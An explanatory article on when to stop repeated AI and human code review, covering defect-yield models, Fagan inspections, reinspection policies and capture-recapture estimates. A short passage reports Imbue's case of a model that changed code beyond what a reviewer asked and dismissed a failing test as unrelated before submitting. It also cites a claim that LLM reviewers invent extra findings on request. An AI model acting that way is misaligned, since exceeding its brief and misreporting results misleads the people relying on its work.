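# When to stop repeated automated review of AI-generated code and other outputs

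## Why repeated review needs a stopping rule

Automated review is the use of software to examine code or text and report its faults. The reviewer is now often a large language model (LLM), and often the author is too. A coding agent, which is an LLM that can edit files and run commands, changes a program, and a second model reviews the change. Many teams repeat the review. The reviewer reports some faults, a programmer or another agent fixes them, and the next review reports more. A stopping rule is the team's condition for ending this cycle.

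Without a stopping rule, repeated review can go on for a long time. *Re-run inconsistency with BugBot, any update?*, a post by Alvin on the user forum of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, describes a pilot of Cursor's AI reviewer that lasted several weeks. The developers trusted the reviewer's findings, but new ones kept appearing on each re-run, and some merge requests (proposed changes waiting for acceptance) needed 19 to 30 runs. The team could not write a policy around a clean review because it "isn't a stable signal". Cursor replied that this was mostly due to nondeterminism, the tendency of a model to give different output for the same input. It added that an LLM asked for ten problems will find ten, and asked for another ten will "scrounge up 10 more".

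That complaint comes from one team, and other deployments seem to need fewer runs per change. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports internal figures for one month of 131,246 review runs on 48,095 merge requests, an average of 2.7 runs each, at an average of $1.19 a run. Cloudflare gives each re-review the earlier findings and their status, which may explain some of the difference. Anthropic's *Code Review*, a commercial service, costs an average of $15 to $25 per review according to its documentation, so 30 runs on one change would cost $450 to $750. The same documentation suggests an instruction to suppress new minor comments after the first review, so that a one-line fix does not end up "reaching round seven on style alone".

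### Findings and defects

A defect is a fault in the code or text under review. A finding is a reviewer's report of a supposed defect, and it may be right, wrong or a repeat. The yield of a review is the number of new defects it finds, so a review can produce many findings and still have a yield of zero.

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) compared single and repeated review by Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 artifacts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. In one condition, the model reviewed each artifact once. In another, it then asked questions, a separate session answered them as the author, and a fresh session reviewed the artifact again with access to the exchange. The second review raised the average number of findings per artifact from 9.3 to 15.2, but planted errors found rose only from 2.64 to 3.03. False positives rose from 5.23 to 8.47,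 and duplicates made up the rest of the increase. Judging the second review by its number of findings would therefore overstate its benefit.

People often confuse two measures of how good a list of findings is. Precision is the share of findings that match a stated set of defects, and the validity rate is the share that an independent check confirms as real defects. The two are equal only if the stated set is complete, which it rarely is. Song's scoring, for instance, counted every report that matched no planted error as false, so any genuine fault already in the material counted against the reviewer. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of 2,457 bugs from 20 code repositories, estimates how many bugs maintainers would eventually fix in the same code, and concludes that a perfect bug finder would score a precision of only 26% to 47% against the benchmark's list.

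Recall is the share of a stated set of defects that the review found. Research on human code inspection calls it effectiveness. Recall has the same weakness, because the set that matters is the defect population (all the defects in the artifact, found or not), and nobody knows its size outside artificial tests, though a team that did could easily decide when to stop.

### Passes and rounds

Repeated review can mean several passes or several rounds. A pass is one complete review of an artifact that does not change between passes. A round is one cycle of review followed by a change to the artifact.

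Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, ran passes. They took an old version of Pillow, a Python imaging library, and had the same model judge the same 8,115 suspicious places in the code ten times over. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, a fairly steady count, but the ten runs together named 243 distinct locations. On average a second run added 32 locations to the first and a third added 18. The code was identical throughout, so every addition came from the reviewer's own variation. (Wu and colleagues did not confirm these findings as real defects, so 32 and 18 are counts of new findings and only an upper limit on yield.)

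In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) used Claude agents to audit eight files, about 7,150 lines in total, that instruct a pipeline of LLM agents. The agents audited the files again after each round of fixes. Nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. If no new defects were introduced and the reviewer did not change, the expected number found would never rise from one round to the next, though actual counts could rise by chance. Here the count rose three times. Calboreanu points to two causes, fixes that created new inconsistencies and audits that grew wider in scope, but a study of a single system cannot separate their effects. The audit ended after the first round that found no defects, but Calboreanu recommends that anyone repeating the study wait for two such rounds in a row.

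Fixes can add defects. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, followed 5,968 sequences in which an LLM wrote configuration files for cloud servers and then repaired them up to five times in response to error reports, including those from a security scanner. In 13.8% of the sequences, a security check passed and then failed after a later repair. Many of those cases were ambiguous, because one check can apply to several resources in a file and fail for only some of them. In 3.3% of the sequences, a check went from passing outright to failing outright. Agyekum and Santos consider this the defensible figure, though it can miss real damage to part of a configuration. The problem may be worse in general-purpose code. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) found that new and subtler vulnerabilities often offset the security fixes in ten-step sequences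 of AI edits.

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a case in which a strong model had correctly fixed a colour-parsing bug and the reviewer requested only additional tests. A weaker model added them but also rewrote the rounding arithmetic. When a test failed, it treated the failure as unrelated and submitted the result. In a controlled set of 15 patches that already passed all their tests, the reviewer raised issues with eight, and one patch got worse after the fixes. The sample is small and the rate is low, but when code already passes every test, another round can only maintain or lower its test score. Any benefit must be in something the tests do not measure.

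When a reviewer makes repeated passes over unchanged output, the set of defects is fixed, so each new defect found leaves one fewer to find. When fixes are made between rounds of review, each round removes the defects that are fixed but adds any that the fixes introduce. If a reviewer catches every defect and each set of fixes introduces three more, the reviewer will find three defects in every round after the first, however many rounds are run.

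Each round also adds to what the reviewer must keep track of. *MCR-Bench*, the benchmark in *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), tests models on review conversations of up to ten rounds. Most models did worse in later rounds, and one typical error was reporting a resolved defect as new.

### Execution and judgement

A check by execution runs a tool on the artifact and observes the result, such as whether a program compiles or a test passes. A check by judgement asks a model to read the artifact and give an opinion. The distinction matters for stopping because a fixed set of tests provides an end point that does not depend on a reviewer's opinion, which can vary from run to run. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) tried rules that halt a coding agent based on its own passing tests. In a replication on 386 new runs, such a rule saved 22.8% of the cost and lost 1.0 point of quality, although the preregistered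 statistical test could not rule out a loss larger than its 2-point margin.

Tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test. A model's review can cover more, but *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that LLM reviewers systematically reject correct code, so a review loop that waits for no objections may continue after the code is correct. Running the code corrected many of these wrongful rejections, but sometimes let buggy code through where the tests were thin. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed blog posts and Reddit threads and found that practitioners disagree about whether handing review over to AI improves or harms code quality.

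### Five families of rule

Most stopping rules belong to one of five families.

- A fixed budget limits passes, rounds, money or time before the review starts.
- A no-new-findings rule ends the review after one clean pass or several; in *A Survey of Software Engineering Practices in Turkey (extended version)* (2014), running every test case without finding more defects appeared to be the most widely used criterion for ending testing.
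- A low-yield rule stops when the rate of new defects falls below a threshold, sometimes after a waiting period in case the drop was chance, an option that *AdaStop* (2026) calls patience.
- A rule based on estimated remaining defects uses the results so far to calculate what is left, as *Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling* (2022) does when it ends testing once the estimated total size of the remaining bugs is small enough.
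- A cost-benefit rule compares the price of further checking with the expected loss from the faults that would otherwise stay in, a formulation that *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019) traces to Dalal and Mallows in 1988.

The families of stopping rules overlap. For example, *AdaStop* sets its low-yield threshold to the cost of one check divided by the value of one fault found, so its rule is also a cost-benefit rule.

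### The simplest yield curve

Several of these rules treat a falling yield as a sign that the work is nearly done. A small model shows when that inference holds. Suppose an artifact contains N defects and does not change. Each pass finds any given defect with probability p, whatever happened on earlier passes. For pass k to be the first to find a particular defect, the previous k − 1 passes must all have missed it, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1), and pass k must then find it, which has probability p. Multiplying the two and adding up over all N defects gives the expected yield of pass k:

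N p (1 − p)^(k−1)

With N = 40 and p = 0.5, the first three passes are expected to find 20, 10 and 5 defects, for a total of 35, leaving 5.

If an output starts with N defects and each pass finds a fraction p of those remaining, N(1 − p)^k defects are left after k passes. The ratio of defects left to defects found in the latest pass is (1 − p)/p after every pass. At p = 0.5 the ratio is 1, so about as many defects remain as the last pass found. In this model, a low yield means that few defects remain, provided p is not small.

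Nielsen and Landauer (1993) used this running total in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*. They wrote the number of problems found by i evaluators as N(1 − (1 − λ)^i), where λ corresponds to p, and the formula closely fitted data from 11 studies of user interfaces. They knew that some problems are much easier to find than others, but they used a single average probability because the simpler model seemed accurate enough for practical purposes. In one of their datasets, 15 people tested an office software package and found 145 problems, including 76 that were each reported by only one person. Nielsen and Landauer took these 76 singletons, or defects reported exactly once, as a sign that more problems remained. When more than half the defects found are singletons, the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next observation is of a defect not seen before,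 is unlikely to be small.

### Falling yield with most defects still present

This hypothetical example shows how badly a single average can mislead. An artifact contains 20 easy defects, each with a 0.8 probability of being found on any pass, and 100 hard ones, each with a 0.02 probability. The formula applies to each group separately, and the total yield is the sum of the two.

| Pass | New easy defects | New hard defects | Total yield | Defects still unfound |
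|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.00 | 2.00 | 18.00 | 102.0 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 1.96 | 5.16 | 96.8 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.92 | 2.56 | 94.3 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.88 | 2.01 | 92.3 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.84 | 1.87 | 90.4 |

After five passes, about 90 of the 120 defects remain, but the team sees only the yields of about 18, 5.2, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.9. The first three resemble those of an artifact that is almost clean, and the one-probability formula, fitted to the first two, would put the total at about 25 defects. The yields drop early because the easy defects run out, so the drop gives almost no information about the hard ones. By the fifth pass, nearly all of the yield comes from hard defects, of which 0.98/0.02, or 49, remain hidden for each one found in that pass.

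The average probability of detecting a defect in a single pass is 0.15 across all 120 defects. If every defect had that probability, five passes would find about 67 of them. With the mixture of easy and hard defects, five passes find only about 30, because later passes mostly detect easy defects that are already on the list.

Someone who looks for the levelling-off near 2 can take it as a warning that defects remain, but real counts are whole numbers and vary from pass to pass. If each defect is also found independently of the others, the fifth pass has about a 15% chance of finding nothing new, even though about 92 defects remain. Finding even half of the hard group would take about 35 passes.

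When an AI review is repeated, some findings often appear in only a few of the runs, but these may not be defects that are hard to detect. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 84.8% of the findings that matched a reference list appeared in all five identical runs, while 49.7% of those not on the list appeared in only one. Findings not on the list could be real defects or false alarms.

Repeated review cannot find some defects at all. Wu and colleagues scanned an old version of Pillow with 21 vulnerabilities that became public later. Sixteen of them never reached the model, because the earlier filtering stages had no rule for them, did not select them or discarded them. Of the five that reached the model, a typical run reported one and the ten runs together reported four. More runs could not have found the other sixteen, for which p was zero.

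## Human code inspection and the decision to inspect again

Software teams had to decide whether to review code a second time long before models reviewed it. Michael Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described the best-known procedure, the formal inspection, after about three years of use at IBM. Fagan later traced the idea to his early career in hardware manufacturing, where engineers who found an error cast in silicon had to scrap the parts and rerun the lot.

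### Fagan's inspection

Fagan thought four people made a good team. The moderator runs the inspection and preferably comes from an unrelated project. The other three are the program's designer, the coder who implemented the design, and a tester.

The team inspects code once it compiles cleanly. Each member first studies it alone, with a list of the error types found most often in recent inspections. The team then meets, and a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the code aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others ask questions. When a question exposes an error, the moderator notes its type and whether it is major or minor. The team then moves on without looking for a fix, because Fagan believed that a team works best with one objective at a time. Afterwards, the coder corrects all the noted errors (the rework), and the moderator checks that none is still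 open (the follow-up).

The follow-up includes a rule for when to inspect again. If the rework has changed more than 5% of the material, the team should reconvene and inspect all of it. If it has changed less, the moderator can check the fixes without the team or call the team back to inspect either the fixes or the whole program.

This rule depends on how much of the code changes, not on how many errors the team found. In a 1,000-line program, 30 one-line corrections change 3% of the code, so the moderator decides whether to reinspect. Rewriting a single 60-line routine changes 6%, so the team must reinspect the whole program. The rule therefore protects mainly against bad fixes. Fagan estimated the number of missed errors from the share that a team usually finds. A team that usually finds half of all errors, and has just found ten, can assume that about ten remain. He also suggested ranking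 a project's modules by errors found per thousand lines, then considering the worst for reinspection or even a complete rewrite.

Fagan did not derive the 5% from a calculation. According to IBM's manual *Inspections in Application Development* (1977), each installation had to tailor its reinspection criteria to its own circumstances.

### How much one inspection finds

Fagan measured recall, which he called error detection efficiency. His best-documented case is a COBOL program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found another 8 per thousand, and neither the acceptance test nor six months of use revealed any more, so recall was 82%. That figure covers both inspections together and counts only errors that somebody eventually noticed. In one systems programming case,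 the two inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

Later averages are lower. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) cites a literature review in which average recall was 57% for code and design documents. *An Evaluation of the Reinspection Decision Policies for Software Code Inspections* (Nalbant, 2005) cites published recall values from 30% to 93%.

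Some of this spread comes from differences between companies, but recall also varies widely under similar conditions. Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* tabulates 16 inspections of specifications with known numbers of planted defects. Each team had six to eight software professionals and about two hours. On one NASA specification with 18 defects, one team found 10 and another found 6. A year later, when the document had 15 defects, two teams found all 15.

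Such variation makes average recall a poor guide to how many defects remain. If the team that found 6 of 18 defects had assumed a recall of 57%, it would have estimated a total of 10 or 11 and expected 4 or 5 to remain, but 12 actually remained.

Reading speed probably accounts for part of the difference. For systems code, Fagan recommended about 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. He also limited sessions to two hours, with at most two a day, because most teams found fewer errors after two hours and recovered only after doing something else. At these rates, a complete inspection by four people took 90 to 100 hours of labour. The Aetna team worked four to six times faster and still reached 82%, though a single business application cannot show how much more a slower reading would have found. The later guidance Nalbant collected is similar to Fagan's, at 100 to 200 lines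 an hour. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001), a study of methods for estimating defect content, lists an appropriate reading rate and experienced inspectors among the known factors in a successful inspection.

### The yield of a second inspection

El Emam and colleagues define a reinspection as a fresh examination of the whole document to find what the first inspection missed. Its purpose therefore differs from that of Fagan's 5% rule, although the work may be the same.

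*Investigating the effect of a second software inspection cycle* (Biffl, Halling and Kohle, 2000) and *Investigating the Cost-Effectiveness of Reinspections in Software Development* (Biffl, Freimut and Laitenberger, 2001) report on an experiment in which 31 student teams inspected a requirements document twice. The defects found in the first inspection were removed before the second, so this was a second round in the sense used here. The 2001 paper found that the benefit and the net gain (benefit minus cost) were both significantly lower the second time, but most teams still had a positive net gain under conservative assumptions. The result depended heavily on the number of major defects and on the benefit assumed for finding them.

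The experiment shows that finding fewer defects is a weak reason to stop, because a second inspection can find far fewer than the first and still be worth the effort. It is uncertain how far this applies to professional code review, since the reviewers were students inspecting a requirements document.

Evidence from industry is less encouraging. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) ran an experiment on a live development project, using one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers each. Some of the two-team inspections required repairs before the second team started. None of these choices significantly affected the share of defects found, but some combinations made the inspection take much longer. Nalbant, summarizing the same experiment, adds that single reviewers did worst and that two did about as well as four.

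An additional check can also take more time than it saves. In a study of coding productivity at IBM, Fagan calculated the hours saved per thousand lines of code by inspections at three successive stages. The design inspection saved 94 hours and the code inspection saved 51, but the third, which checked whether the programmers had carried out the unit test plan, took 20 hours more than it saved. The three inspections covered different work, so these figures do not measure the effect of inspecting the same code repeatedly.

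To judge beforehand whether a second inspection is worth the effort, a team has to predict how many defects it will find. Nalbant describes two simple formulas for this, both of which assume the same reviewers and process. The optimistic one assumes that the team will find as many defects per hour as before. The other multiplies the optimistic prediction by the estimated share of defects still in the document.

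Suppose the first inspection found 12 of an estimated 20 defects, and the second will take equally long. The optimistic formula predicts 12 more, which is impossible because only 8 remain. The discounted formula predicts 12 × 8/20, or 4.8. The simple yield curve with N = 20 and p = 0.6 also predicts 4.8 for the second pass. Both predictions are too high if the remaining 8 defects are harder to find.

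### Asking the reviewers

Companies that did reinspect often relied on informal rules. Some let the participants decide at the end of the meeting. Others compared the number of defects found with the numbers from past inspections, and took a high number as a sign of a poor document and a low one as a sign of a poor inspection. El Emam and colleagues object that this works only if inspections vary in quality more than documents do. Otherwise, a good document goes back for a second inspection because it contains few defects. Another rule of thumb is to assume that as many defects remain as the team found, which is correct only when the team found half of them.

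Statistical methods can estimate the total number of defects from the overlap between reviewers' lists. El Emam and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which each reviewer estimates the percentage of defects they have found. Dividing the number found by that percentage gives an estimate of the total, so a reviewer who found 15 defects and guessed 75% would be estimating a total of 20. Thirty professional engineers at Bosch Telecom took part, in three sessions of ten. Each session used a different C module, with 375 to 666 lines and 8 to 11 known defects, most of them planted. The engineers read the code alone, with a checklist of 27 questions, and then made their estimates.

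El Emam and colleagues scored each estimate by its relative error, which is the estimate minus the true total, divided by the true total. The median error was zero, which means only that no more than half the estimates were too high and no more than half were too low. The quartiles were −0.25 and +0.21, so about a quarter of the engineers were at least 25% too low and another quarter were at least 21% too high. One engineer, who normally worked on a different platform, overestimated the total by far more than 21%.

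An error in the estimated total becomes a larger percentage error in the number of defects that remain. If a module has 20 defects and an engineer has found 12, 8 remain. An estimate that is 25% too low gives a total of 15, so the engineer expects 3 more. An estimate that is 21% too high gives a total of about 24, so the engineer expects about 12 more. Both estimates lie at the edges of the middle half of the results. The low one would justify stopping and the high one would justify another inspection, but a team with a single estimate cannot tell whether it is too low or too high.

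El Emam and colleagues then tested decisions based on the estimates. They set a limit on the defects per thousand lines that could remain, and counted how often an estimate led to the right choice between passing a module and reinspecting it. They compared this with a policy of never reinspecting, since reinspections were rare at Bosch Telecom. Under lenient limits the two approaches did equally well, because nearly every module should have passed. Under strict limits the estimates did much better, and they were rarely if ever worse. The results were similar when the criterion was a minimum recall instead.

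Under a strict limit, however, almost every module needs another inspection, so a policy of never reinspecting is easy to beat. Always reinspecting would also beat it, but El Emam and colleagues did not test that policy. They also did not compare the engineers with the statistical methods, and they counted all defects equally, regardless of severity.

Other evidence on such estimates is mixed. El Emam and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Richard Selby in which code readers' estimates of their own recall correlated well with their actual recall (R = 0.79). But Nalbant reports that a 2000 study by Biffl found a tendency to underestimate the total number of defects. Padberg argues that underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating, because it is better to reinspect a good document than to pass a bad one.

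### Simulating reinspection policies

Nalbant compared reinspection policies by simulation. Each run simulated the inspection, possible reinspection, testing and customer use of 1,000 lines of code with 26 defects. Defects were major or minor, and easy or difficult to find. A reviewer's chance of finding a defect was its detectability multiplied by the reviewer's ability. Nalbant varied the conditions between runs, including the share of defects that were difficult to find, which ranged from 20% to 80%.

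The policies applied five criteria with various thresholds. A team would reinspect if:

- the estimated recall of the first inspection was too low
- the estimated density of remaining defects was too high
- the density was too high and a reinspection was likely to bring it within the limit
- the recall was too low and a reinspection was likely to raise it enough
- the expected saving in staff hours, minus the cost of the reinspection, was large enough

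Oddly, because a reinspection must be likely to succeed, a document goes straight to testing if it is so bad that one more inspection cannot bring it within the limit.

Nalbant measured total staff hours, the number of major defects that reached users, and schedule delay, which was taken as the share of runs that included a reinspection. Nalbant ranked the policies under different weightings of these three measures and recommended reinspecting when an inspection is estimated to have found less than about 75% of the major defects. The best policy was neither to always reinspect nor to never reinspect.

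The model's time estimates help explain the emphasis on major defects. Any defect takes one hour to correct during inspection. A minor defect takes 4 hours in testing and 16 after release, while a major one takes 6 to 8 hours in testing and six to eight times as long after release (36 to 64 hours). A reinspection by four reviewers takes 45 hours before any corrections. Catching one major defect that would otherwise reach users can therefore make up for most or all of the time spent on the reinspection, whereas it would take about three minor defects to do the same.

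A threshold of 75% is high compared with the results of published inspections. A team with the average recall of 57% would have to inspect again. If it then found 57% of the remaining defects, its combined recall would be about 82%, enough to pass. The 82% estimate is optimistic if the first inspection found most of the easy defects.

The 75% threshold is also hard to apply to a small program. If a quarter of the 26 defects are major, there are six or seven of them. If there are seven, a team that finds five has a recall of 71% and would reinspect, while a team that finds six has a recall of 86% and would not. A single defect can therefore change the decision, and the team can only estimate the total. The simulation also assumes that fixes introduce no defects and that reviewers report no false ones, so 75% is only a reasonable starting value for a team with similar costs.

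### Applying these rules to AI review

A decision rule set beforehand is as useful with an AI reviewer as with a human one. El Emam and colleagues warn that a team behind schedule may exaggerate how much it has found in order to pass a document. A limit on the size of the rework is harder to get around this way, because anyone can measure the change. With a coding agent, the team should measure what the agent changed, which in Imbue's example was more than the reviewer had requested.

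Teams should also count major defects separately, because a model may keep reporting minor defects long after it has stopped finding major ones. The count is meaningful only if every pass defines "major" the same way. Fagan had the moderator classify defects, and an AI review loop needs a person or a separate check to do the same.

Fagan's time limits have no direct equivalent in automated review, because a model does not tire after two hours and every new session starts in the same state. The Bosch Telecom result is about experienced engineers judging their own work, so it is not evidence that a model can estimate its own recall.

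An AI review also costs far less than 90 hours of labour, so a rule that balances the cost of a pass against the defects it finds would allow many more AI passes. But someone still has to check the findings, and Nalbant's model leaves out that cost because it assumes reviewers never raise false alarms. If false positives are as common as in Song's experiment, checking the findings may cost more than running the AI review.

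Human inspectors are also more independent of each other than repeated runs of one model. If four reviewers each find half of the defects and their misses are unrelated, only about 6% of the defects will get past all four. Human reviewers miss some of the same defects, so the real figure is higher, but Fagan's team combined a designer, a coder and a tester, who read the code with different concerns. Four runs of one model have the same training and usually the same instructions. They are likely to miss many of the same defects, and a fifth run will probably miss them too.

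## Estimating remaining defects from reviewer overlap

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the size of a population from the overlap between samples. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch a second sample. The share of the second sample that carries marks is an estimate of the share of the population caught the first time, so if few animals carry marks, many have probably never been caught.

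In code review, defects take the place of animals and reviewers the place of catches. Two reviewers read the same code separately, and a defect that both report counts as a recapture. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea's use in software to 1972, when Mills proposed planting artificial defects and estimating the number of real ones from the share of planted ones that a tester found. A year later, Basin replaced the planted defects with a second tester. Eick and colleagues brought the method to inspections in the early 1990s, using design documents. They did not know how many defects the documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought they did, which is weak evidence that the estimates were right.

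### The two-reviewer estimate

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 defects, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. A found 6 of B's 10 defects, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all the defects in the code, then A's 12 defects are 60% of the total, and the total is 20. The general formula is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of defects the two reviewers found, and m is the number they both found. In the example, N = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so an estimated 4 remain.

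*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the same result by directly estimating the number of defects that neither reviewer found. B found 6 of the 12 defects that A found, or half. If the reviewers work independently, B should also find about half of the defects that A missed. B found 4 of those, so B probably missed another 4.

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate can be biased in small samples, and it fails when the lists have nothing in common, because m is then zero. Chapman published a corrected formula in 1951:

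N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the example, Chapman's formula gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4 defects in total, so about 3.4 remain. The formula always produces an estimate, even when the reviewers share no defects. Here that estimate would be 142 in total, but with so little overlap it would be very uncertain.

Even when the overlap is moderate, the estimate depends heavily on chance. The following table shows the Lincoln-Petersen estimates if the code contains 20 defects, of which A finds a random 12 and B a random 10.

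| Defects on both lists | Probability | Different defects found | Estimated total | Estimated remaining | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% | 18 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 24.0% | 17 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 3 |
| 6 | 35.0% | 16 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 7 | 24.0% | 15 | 17.1 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 8 | 7.5% | 14 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 6 |

When the overlap is small by chance, the reviewers have found more distinct defects and fewer remain, but the estimate of remaining defects rises. The reverse happens when the overlap is large by chance. A team that relied on the estimate would therefore tend to keep reviewing after finding more of the defects and stop after finding fewer.

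A confidence interval shows some of this uncertainty. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) argues that intervals are preferable to single estimates, and tests log-normal intervals on data from two inspection experiments. A log-normal interval suits the problem because its lower end cannot fall below the number of defects already found. For the example, the standard variance formula for Chapman's estimate gives a 95% interval of about 17 to 31 total defects, or 1 to 15 remaining. That range is too wide to settle most decisions about another review. The interval also covers only chance variation, so it can be badly wrong if the method's assumptions do not hold.

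### What the estimate assumes

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate assumes a closed population, meaning the defects do not change between reviews. If a programmer fixes A's 12 defects before B starts, B cannot find them and the overlap is zero. The method therefore works only when all the reviews cover the same version.

It also assumes that the team can tell when two findings describe the same defect. In the inspections that Briand and colleagues analysed, a defect could appear in several places in a document and inspectors could describe it differently, so two people merged the lists by hand. If the team overlooks two of the six matches between A and B, the estimated total rises from 20 to 30.

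False findings can also distort the estimate. If A and B each report three false defects that the other does not, the estimate becomes 15 × 13 / 6, or 32.5. Briand and colleagues did not have this problem because they knew all the defects in advance. Song's experiment showed that teams using AI reviewers do, so they should check the findings before calculating the overlap.

The reviewers must also work independently, so that B is no more likely to find a defect because A found it. If they discuss the code before writing their lists, the lists will probably overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If one looks for security faults and the other for performance problems, the lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. Fagan's mix of designer, coder and tester could therefore make this estimate less accurate even if it finds more defects. El-Emam and Laitenberger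 advise against assigning reviewers different types of defect, but also against choosing reviewers with the same specialization.

Finally, the estimate allows for one reviewer being better than the other, but it assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. When they are not, both reviewers tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. In the earlier example, the artifact has 20 easy defects and 100 hard ones, with detection probabilities of 0.8 and 0.02. Two independent reviewers would each find about 18 defects, with about 12.8 in common. The estimated total would be about 25, but the actual total is 120.

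### Allowing for easy and hard defects

Biologists face the same problem, because some animals are harder to catch than others. Applied to review, one of their models, Mh (h for heterogeneity), gives each defect its own detection probability but treats all reviewers as equally able. Another, Mth, also lets reviewers differ by multiplying the reviewer's ability by the defect's detectability. Mth does not describe a reviewer who is good at finding one type of defect and poor at another, because it applies the same ability to every defect.

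A common way to estimate the total under Mh is the jackknife, which Burnham and Overton published in 1978. It starts from the number of defects the team would miss with one fewer reviewer. Suppose four reviewers find 20 different defects, including 8 singletons. Removing one reviewer removes the defects only that reviewer found, which is 8/4 = 2 on average, so three reviewers would find about 18.

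The simplest version of the jackknife then assumes that the number of missed defects is inversely proportional to the number of reviewers. Three reviewers would miss 4/3 as many as four. The only total that fits is 26, with three reviewers missing 8 and four missing 6. If k reviewers find D different defects, of which f₁ are singletons, the formula is:

N = D + f₁ × (k − 1) / k

More elaborate versions also use the number of defects that exactly two reviewers found, exactly three, and so on.

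The jackknife improves on the Lincoln-Petersen estimate when detectability varies moderately, but it cannot account for defects that reviewers almost never find. On the artifact with 120 defects, five passes would find about 30, including about 9 found by only one pass. The simple jackknife would estimate the total at about 37.

The detection profile method, which Wohlin and Runeson proposed in 1998, estimates the total number of defects by fitting a curve. The team counts how many reviewers found each defect and plots the counts from highest to lowest. It then fits a falling exponential curve and extends it past the last defect found. The estimated total is the last position at which the curve is at least 0.5. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) gives an example in which the fitted curve is 5.155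 × e^(−0.087x). This curve falls below 0.5 between the 26th and 27th positions, so the estimate is 26 defects.

The curve can overestimate the total when inspectors have found most of the defects. In another example from the same paper, a team found 13 of 15 defects, and at least two inspectors found each of the 13. With no defects found by only one inspector, the curve fell so slowly that its coefficients imply about 28 defects. Briand and colleagues therefore proposed using the exponential only when the counts fit its shape, with at least as many defects found by one inspector as by two, at least as many by two as by three, and so on. Otherwise, they proposed fitting a straight line.

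### Accuracy with known defects

The 2001 study by Briand and colleagues tested six estimators on inspections of requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected each of the eight documents or document versions. To study smaller teams, Briand and colleagues combined the individual results, since six inspectors, for example, can form 20 teams of three. They considered a median error of more than 20% too large for practical use and also rejected estimators that occasionally produced extreme values.

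No estimator met this standard with fewer than four inspectors. With two, the jackknife's median error was −52%, so a typical estimate was less than half the true total. The maximum likelihood version of the Lincoln-Petersen model had a median error of −45%. With three inspectors, the errors were −28% and −34%, respectively. Some other estimators had median errors closer to zero but occasionally gave absurd results, such as an estimate for a team of three that was 15 times the true number. An earlier version of the study, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), had already set the minimum at four inspectors.

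The jackknife does so badly with two reviewers because the simple formula then adds half the number of singletons to the number of defects found. Even if the two lists have nothing in common, the estimate is only 1.5 times the number found, so it can never imply that the reviewers missed more than a third of the defects.

With four or more inspectors, models that let defects differ in detectability had median errors of 5% to 16%. Letting inspectors differ in ability as well did not clearly improve the estimates, perhaps because all the inspectors were experienced. Briand and colleagues recommended Mh with the jackknife, which was less prone to extreme overestimates and always produced an estimate with teams of this size. The number of defects mattered less than the number of inspectors, and above about 12 defects, having more barely reduced the median error.

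These results come from only eight documents, some of which were revised versions of others, and none of which were code. The many simulated teams shared members, so they do not count as separate experiments. The case against using two inspectors is still fairly strong, because the errors were so large and mostly in the same direction.

In the 1998 comparison, which used the NASA documents with 15 to 18 defects, Briand and colleagues found that even their improved version of the detection profile method was no major advance on the jackknife. With two inspectors, its worst overestimate was 233%, against 13% for the jackknife. With five inspectors, its worst was 27%, against 87% for the jackknife. They therefore suggested using the detection profile method when its curve fits the data closely (an R² above 0.8 that is also statistically significant) and the jackknife otherwise. This combination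 avoided the extreme errors and was about as accurate as the jackknife on average. But they chose and tested the rule on the same inspections, so its advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

### Correcting estimates from past inspections

Since most of the errors were underestimates, a team might try scaling its estimates up. If past estimates were typically 52% too low, multiplying each new one by about 2.1 would correct the typical estimate. The 2001 study tested this by calculating each document's correction from the results for the other documents.

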